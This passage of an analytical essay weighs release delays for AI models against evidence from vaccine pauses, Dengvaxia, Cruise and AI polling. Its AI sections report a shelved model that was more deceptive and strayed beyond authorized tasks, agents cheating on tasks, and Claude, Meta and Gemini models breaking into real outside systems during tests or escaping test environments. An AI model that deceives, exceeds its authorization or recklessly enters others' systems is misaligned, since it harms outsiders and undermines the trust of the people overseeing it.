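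| Open-weight model | Closed model or level it matched | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January–September 2025 | Best closed models | AISI | 6–10 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, on short tasks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), on short tasks | Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026), on simulated networks | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | AISI | Just under 7 months |
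| GLM-5.3 (August 2026), on building attacks | Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Fasano and colleagues | Just under 5 months |

Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a combined index from the research group Epoch AI and puts GLM-5.3 further behind the best closed models than Anthropic's test does. The lag also depends on the task. In July, AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most serious kind of attack on any of 41 known flaws, while the leading models achieved it on about 20. It completed an average of 17 steps of the 32-step network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

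That gap closed quickly. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed the hardest network. Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, so the lag was between four and five months. By then, Mythos 5 was no longer Anthropic's best model.

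These dates suggest that a restriction keeps hacking ability without safeguards scarce for about four to seven months, and five is a reasonable guess. Outsiders took about as long to copy GPT-2 in 2019. Other abilities might stay scarce for less time. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general ability, and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3.

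#### Was five months enough?

Anthropic's policy in 2026 gave maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before the company made it public. Maintainers who received a report in the first 53 days of Glasswing would therefore reach the deadline before GLM-5.3's weights came out. Those who received one later could meet the deadline and still have an unfixed flaw when the weights came out. With a 30-day limit, the deadline would have fallen before the release for reports from the first 113 days.

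Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time maintainers have to fix flaws before they are published. From January 2027, maintainers will have 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others, because other models are increasingly likely to find the same ones. When some serious flaws passed the earlier 90-day limit, Anthropic did not publish them and gave their maintainers another 30 days. A shorter deadline helps only if maintainers can meet it, because otherwise publication reveals an unfixed flaw to attackers.

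A longer delay before release would have had the same weakness. By October, people had not yet checked about four-fifths of Anthropic's findings, and thousands of those they had checked were still not fixed. Another five months of delay would have protected more people only if reviewers and maintainers had kept working through the backlog.

The evidence on what happened after the head start ended is mixed. According to Blanco, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, said that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6. But attackers rarely announce which model they used, so such attacks may still have happened.

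Later that month, some people used the name "Black October" for a wave of critical flaw disclosures, including one in the code-hosting service GitLab. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls it the moment when the risks started to materialize, but also sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working. Although disclosures are not attacks, the wave suggests that much important software remained unrepaired six months after Glasswing began.

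A writer at Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to strengthen their defenses instead. The dates support the first claim if winning means permanent control. But a restriction that lasts a few months can still give people some time to build stronger defenses, and its value depends on how much repair work they finish in that time.

### Moonshot and Z.ai tried something else

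Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous before publishing its weights. It removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The previous model had scored 33%.

Removing the material seems to have reduced the score about as much as a delay of two to four weeks would have. Kimi K3 came out on July 16 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, so without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 points in 99 days. At a steady pace, the 9.5 points lost to the removal equal about 16 days of progress. Gains get harder as a score nears 100%, and a calculation that allows for this by using odds instead of points gives about 27 days. Both figures are rough because they come from two models and one test.

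AISI's results lead to a similar conclusion, since Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a restricted model from June even without the material. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and planning, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Unlike a delay, the reduction has no set end date, but anyone with the weights can train the model further and may be able to restore the missing ability. Defenders also lose some of this ability, because finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to attack.

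Z.ai let selected security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes. That might be long enough for partners to find an obvious fault, but it is hardly long enough for maintainers to repair what they found. The delay also seems to have changed little about the model itself, since Fasano and colleagues concluded a month later that Z.ai had released it without meaningful safeguards.

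### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), the Wall Street Journal found that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorized.

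This is a rare public case of a pre-release test changing a company's decision. OpenAI had released the GPT-4o update in 2025 despite its testers' doubts, but ordinary users never encountered the problem in GPT-6.1 Astra. They kept using older models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the harm prevented is the difference between the two models' accident rates, multiplied by how much people would have used the new one. OpenAI's tests are evidence that the new model's rate would have been higher, but nobody has measured either rate.

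OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. In early December the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which tests how often AI agents cheat on tasks. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate in the comparison, while Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1%.

The evidence doesn't establish that the delay caused that result. Gray Swan's figures don't include GPT-6.1 Astra, so they can't show an improvement, and cheating on a task is only one kind of bad behavior. OpenAI may also have changed the training in ways it had planned before the tests. As with GPT-4, measuring the effect of the wait would require running the same tests before and after it, including some that OpenAI's engineers had not used to guide the repairs. The decision did, however, keep a model that had failed its tests from reaching the public.

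### Accidents before release

Withholding a model from release doesn't prevent it from causing harm during testing. Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company explains that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models also discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

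Meta confirmed a similar case, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). OpenAI and independent security researchers had also revealed cases of agents escaping from test environments, according to Wired's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026).

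Like Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber test car, the victims were outsiders who had not agreed to take part in a test. In both cases the technology made a mistake and the company had not set up the test safely. Delaying release fixes neither problem. Better barriers between test systems and the internet would reduce the danger immediately, whatever the release date.

These reports can't show how risky testing is without the number of test runs. They may also have clustered because the first disclosure gave other companies a reason to search their own records. But at the same level of protection, more test runs mean more chances of a break-in. A company that delays a release to test more therefore has to make its tests safer too, or the delay will protect future users but harm people whose systems the model enters by mistake.

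## Do delays and pauses cost public trust?

Critics of delay argue that holding a product back makes people fear it. Researchers could test this in the spring of 2021, when governments paused two Covid vaccines over rare blood clots while other vaccines stayed in use. These pauses came after release, so they provide little evidence about longer waits before release. But researchers measured the public's reaction to them better than its reaction to almost any other safety decision.

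### The AstraZeneca suspensions

By March 10, 2021, European regulators had received 30 reports of clotting problems among about 5 million people given AstraZeneca's vaccine. Denmark, Norway and Iceland stopped using it the next day, and many other European countries followed within a week. On March 18 the European Medicines Agency, the EU's drug regulator, said that the benefits outweighed the risks, and most countries resumed using the vaccine within days.

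Petersen, Jørgensen and Lindholt (2021), in *Did the European suspension of the AstraZeneca vaccine decrease vaccine acceptance*, asked people in eight Western countries whether they would follow official advice to get a Covid vaccine. After March 10, agreement fell by 11 percentage points in the five countries that suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine and by one point in the three that did not. The March 10 baseline is uncertain because only about 70 people per country would have answered that day.

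*Information and vaccine hesitancy* (Agosti, Toffolutti and colleagues, 2022), a larger study, also found a drop in willingness to get vaccinated. It used answers from 35,390 people in 28 countries, recruited through social media. The share who were unlikely to get a Covid vaccine rose by 6.8 percentage points more in countries that suspended AstraZeneca than in the others (95% range 4.0 to 9.5).

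The effect seems to have been brief. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* (Carrieri, Guthmuller and Wübker, 2023), which probably uses the same survey, found that hesitancy rose by four points in the week after the suspensions and then mostly returned to its earlier level. Hesitancy barely changed among people with high trust in science. Petersen and colleagues also saw some recovery in April.

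A Danish study, *Sustained COVID-19 vaccine willingness after safety concerns over Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine*, found no drop in willingness. Petersen and colleagues object that it compared late March with February. Willingness had been rising in between, which could have hidden a fall. But they also mention a second, daily set of Danish data, where a yes-or-no question showed no drop either. Some people may have become less certain without changing their minds.

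#### Did fewer people get vaccinated?

Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, measured doses instead of opinions. They compared 19 countries that paused the vaccine with nine that did not, up to early May 2021, and adjusted for vaccine supply. The share of adults with a first dose of any Covid vaccine was half a percentage point lower in the countries that paused, which could easily be chance. Uptake of AstraZeneca's vaccine was half a point higher there, which could also be chance.

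This is reassuring, but the first estimate has a margin of error of about six points either way, so the study could have missed a real drop of several points. The study also leaves out Denmark and Norway, which never resumed. Doses were scarce that spring, so if one person refused an appointment, someone else in the queue could take it, and the total would stay the same.

In Italy, by contrast, AstraZeneca vaccinations fell well below their expected level after a four-day suspension. VoxEU's *Perceived risk and vaccine hesitancy* describes a study that compared AstraZeneca and Pfizer doses, which had followed parallel trends before the suspension. Once vaccinations resumed, AstraZeneca doses were 55% lower than the earlier pattern predicted, and two weeks later they were 58% lower. The gap was wider in regions where more people searched online for "thrombosis" and narrower where Covid had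 been more common.

The Italian figure overstates the number of people who went without a vaccine, because someone who switched from AstraZeneca to Pfizer lowers one count and raises the other, widening the gap by two doses. Jain and Lorgelly's European comparison estimates only what a country's own pause added to the effect of the bad news, because people in countries that never paused had also heard about the clots, and many may have avoided the vaccine for that reason. The Italian figure includes much of the effect of both the pause and the news. In the Italian study, demand held up until the authorities acted, which suggests that the official decision frightened people more than the early news reports had.

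An official all-clear may have restored some of the lost trust. In *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) compared people in and around Luxembourg who answered a survey just before the European Medicines Agency's statement with those who answered just after. The share willing to get vaccinated rose by almost 50 percentage points, from about a third to more than four-fifths. A change that large within hours is hard to believe, and the estimate rests on about 130 answers, with a 95% range of 21 to 83 points. An increase is plausible, but its size here is not a good guide to what a regulator can achieve elsewhere.

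### The Johnson & Johnson pause

On April 13, 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended pausing use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after six recipients developed a clotting disorder. They lifted the pause ten days later. Because the pause was nationwide, we can't compare states that paused with states that didn't, but Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines remained available and provide a rough comparison.

Demand for Johnson & Johnson's Covid vaccine fell sharply after the pause. In its *Poll*, SurveyMonkey asked unvaccinated people who wanted a vaccine which ones they would accept, and YouGov asked Americans in general whether Johnson & Johnson's was safe. Northwestern University's *Attitudes toward vaccination more favorable after J&J vaccine pause* (2021) reports a survey of more than 18,750 people about Covid vaccines of any brand.

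| Survey | Measure | Before the pause | After the announcement | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurveyMonkey | Would accept Johnson & Johnson's vaccine | 47% | 19% | – |
| YouGov | Consider Johnson & Johnson's vaccine safe | 52% | 37% | 45% (mid-May) |
| Northwestern University | In the two groups keenest on Covid vaccination | 70% | 69% | 70% (after the pause) |

Willingness to take Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine held steady or rose slightly in the SurveyMonkey poll. Hsieh, Rak and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy*, found no significant change in the trend of general hesitancy in a large Census Bureau survey, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety. The pause mostly damaged trust in the J&J vaccine, and part of that damage lasted at least a month.

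#### The case that the pause did serious harm

Vaccinations in the United States slowed sharply that April, and some economists blamed the pause. Marginal Revolution's *The Disastrous J&J Pause* (2021) points out that vaccination had been speeding up among the young, who had started later, and then plunged among them too. This is evidence against the usual alternative explanation, that the country was running out of people eager to be vaccinated.

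In *Modeling Vaccination as a Diffusion Process*, an undergraduate thesis at Stanford, Kohler (2022) modeled how the rollout would have continued without the pause. Kohler estimated that 11 million fewer Americans had a first dose by mid-June than without it, with the shortfall spread across all brands. That could have led to as many as 500 extra Covid deaths, far more than the clot deaths the pause probably prevented.

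The estimate depends on how fast the number of unvaccinated people who wanted a dose would have fallen without the pause, and it was already falling very fast. According to KFF's *Vaccine Monitor* (2021), the share of adults who had had a dose rose from 32% to 56% in about a month, while the share who wanted one as soon as possible fell from 30% to 9%. If a model's timing of this turning point was off by a week or two, the pause could appear to have caused a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

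Still, the steady survey results don't disprove Kohler's figure. Eleven million people are about 4% of American adults, and some of them may have kept telling pollsters they wanted a vaccine while putting off getting it. In the KFF survey, 7% of unvaccinated adults said the news had made them less likely to want any Covid vaccine. The figure was 18% among Hispanic women.

#### Can a pause reassure people?

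Supporters of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause hoped it would show the public that vaccine safety was being monitored. The White House claimed that confidence in the vaccines had risen afterwards, and PolitiFact's *Did Johnson & Johnson pause harm vaccine confidence?* found some polling evidence for this.

The most detailed study is *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022). The researchers gave people a short description of the clotting problem and the pause, then asked how it affected their trust in vaccine safety monitoring. About 34% trusted the monitoring more, 40% reported no change, and roughly a quarter trusted it less. The answers depended heavily on whether people already trusted the CDC. Among those who did, 47% became more confident in the monitoring and 13% became less confident, compared with 19%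 and 52% among those who did not.

These are self-reported reasons, and someone who never wanted a vaccine can easily cite the pause. In the same survey, 43% of unvaccinated people said the information made them less willing to take Pfizer's or Moderna's vaccine, yet demand for those vaccines did not fall in the SurveyMonkey poll.

Salmon and colleagues also found that hesitancy among unvaccinated Americans rose by 0.7 points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then leveled off. Some of that rise occurred only because willing people got vaccinated and left the group. Among everyone surveyed, about 43% were both unvaccinated and hesitant before the pause, 43% during it and 40% afterwards. The pause may have slowed a decline in hesitancy, but it did not start a lasting rise.

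*The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions* (de Vries, Claassen and colleagues, 2022) found that Dutch trust in the government's vaccination campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale after the AstraZeneca suspension. People's general willingness to get vaccinated did not change.

#### When there is no other vaccine

Americans and Europeans could usually get a different vaccine. South Africa had to rely on Johnson & Johnson's for its health workers. After the United States paused that vaccine, South Africa did too, for two weeks, just as a large wave of infections was beginning. Hilda Bastian, who reviewed 12 studies in PLOS Blogs' *So What Was the Impact of Those Covid Vax Safety Pauses?*, thinks the pause mattered more there than in Europe or America, although she found no study of its consequences there. As with the first rotavirus vaccine,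 a country with more to lose adopted a precaution that did Americans little harm.

### Dengvaxia, a rollout that went too fast

In April 2016 the Philippines began giving schoolchildren Dengvaxia, a new vaccine against dengue, a mosquito-borne disease. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi, announced that the vaccine could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had never been infected. The government suspended the program. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*. An estimated 80–85% of children that age had already had dengue, so roughly 125,000 to 166,000 of those vaccinated were in the group at risk.

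The vaccine protected only partially, so some vaccinated children would have caught dengue anyway. This made it hard to tell which later illnesses the vaccine had caused, but the public and the media widely blamed it for these children's illnesses and deaths.

The Vaccine Confidence Project, a London research group, surveyed Filipinos in 2015 and 2018. The share who strongly agreed that vaccines are important fell from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe fell from 82% to 21%. These falls include people who moved from strong to mild agreement, so they don't mean that most Filipinos had turned against vaccines. But the change was much larger than any measured after the Covid pauses, and it lasted longer. The project's later study, *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, found that confidence had begun to recover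 by 2019 but was still below its 2015 level.

Researchers disagree about how much this harmed children's health. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of parents and other caregivers in one province, attributes outbreaks of measles and polio to a collapse in vaccination caused by the scare. *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance* (2025) gives a similar account.

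The Dengvaxia scare was probably not the only cause of the measles outbreaks, because measles vaccination was already falling before the vaccine's danger became known. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery* describes long-standing shortages of health workers and difficulties in reaching people across thousands of islands. Measles spreads widely once enough unprotected children have accumulated, and many of the children unprotected in 2018 had missed their doses in earlier years. The scare probably made the outbreaks worse, but no one has shown by how much. Dengvaxia went only to certain regions, so one test would be whether measles vaccination fell further there than elsewhere, though this could miss some of the effect because the frightening news reached the whole country.

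Haste alone doesn't explain the loss of trust in the Philippines, and more caution would not necessarily have prevented it. Filipinos learned of a real danger to children who had already received the vaccine, the program stopped abruptly, and politicians fought over who was to blame. A longer wait would have helped only if Sanofi had used it to find the danger. A smaller first stage would have left fewer families afraid for their own children, whether or not it revealed the danger sooner.

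### Cruise and the cost of concealment

Trust in a technology company can suffer from an accident or from what the company does afterwards. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco on October 2, 2023. The public learned of the collision at once, but only on October 24 did California's regulator accuse the company of withholding information about the dragging.

The motoring association AAA surveys American drivers every year about self-driving vehicles. In early 2023, 68% said they were afraid of them, up from 55% a year earlier. In early 2024, a few months after the Cruise crash in San Francisco, the figure was 66%. The large increase in fear therefore came before the crash, with no further increase after it. However, many drivers may never have heard of Cruise, and the reaction could have been stronger in San Francisco than nationally.

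A yearly survey can't separate the reaction to the crash from the reaction to the concealment. That would take interviews with the same people before the crash on October 2, in the three weeks between the crash and the accusation, and after the accusation. The regulator's behavior is more informative. It had asked Cruise to halve its fleet for a time over earlier incidents, but it let the company keep operating after the crash. It suspended the permits when it concluded that Cruise had misrepresented the facts. Waymo kept its permits and went on expanding, so most of the damage fell on one supplier, as with the vaccines.

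### Did OpenAI cry wolf?

When OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2 model in 2019, critics accused it of exaggerating the danger to get publicity, and the announcement did attract attention. OpenAI employees said they feared misuse and wanted to set an example. Their account is evidence against the accusation, although they had an obvious interest in giving it. OpenAI could also have been sincerely worried and still have welcomed the publicity.

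The more important claim is that people ignore later alarms after one that seems false. Suppose that one new model in five is dangerous, and that a company warns about 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the harmless ones. A listener who knows these rates should expect about 69% of warnings to be right. If the listener concludes from a false alarm that the company warns about half of all harmless models, the figure falls to 31%.

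A cautious company should expect many of its worries to prove unfounded. If it delays models that each have a 10% chance of causing serious harm, about nine in ten of those delays will look unnecessary afterwards, even if the policy is sensible. It can protect its credibility by stating how likely it thinks the harm is. OpenAI said it was unsure about GPT-2, but many people remember only that it called the model too dangerous to release.

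There is little evidence that OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model at first made later warnings less credible. When VulnCheck accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos Preview, it cited attack figures, not GPT-2, and Simon Willison accepted Anthropic's restriction on the first day. We can't tell from either reaction what people would have believed if OpenAI had published GPT-2 in full. Researchers could remind a random half of participants about GPT-2, show everyone the same new warning, and compare how much each half believes it.

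### What people say they want from AI

Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% held this view, while 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were not sure. Around the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of Democrats (71%), Republicans (66%) and independents (59%) also thought the pace was too quick. In October, an AP-NORC poll again found that most US adults think AI is developing too fast.

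In a Fox News poll, eight in 10 voters preferred a careful approach to AI that manages potential risks to the country over rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. This suggests that competition with a foreign rival does not persuade most voters to favor speed. It doesn't show that 80% want AI to slow down, because the poll had no middle option and someone content with the current pace could also prefer "careful" to "rapid".

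People are nonetheless using AI more. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share of adults who use AI every day in their personal lives rose from 14% in April 2025 to 21% in November, while the share who never use it fell from 51% to 38%. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found that use rose as opinions of AI soured. People can use a chatbot and still want the whole industry to slow down, so distrust of AI in general is a poor guide to whether they will use a particular product.

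These polls also don't show that a delay would increase trust. The questions were about the speed of the entire field, not about one company holding back one model for three months. Seven in 10 Americans in the Quinnipiac University poll expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, and someone who wants a slower pace because of that has little reason to be reassured by longer safety tests.

People can also approve of caution and still avoid the product. Many Americans trusted vaccine monitoring more because of the Johnson & Johnson pause, but demand for the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell by more than half. An AI company that announces a delay for safety reasons might likewise earn respect for its honesty while convincing customers that its model is dangerous. Researchers could test this by telling a random half of a model's prospective users about a real delay and its reasons, then comparing how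 much each half trusts the company and uses the model.
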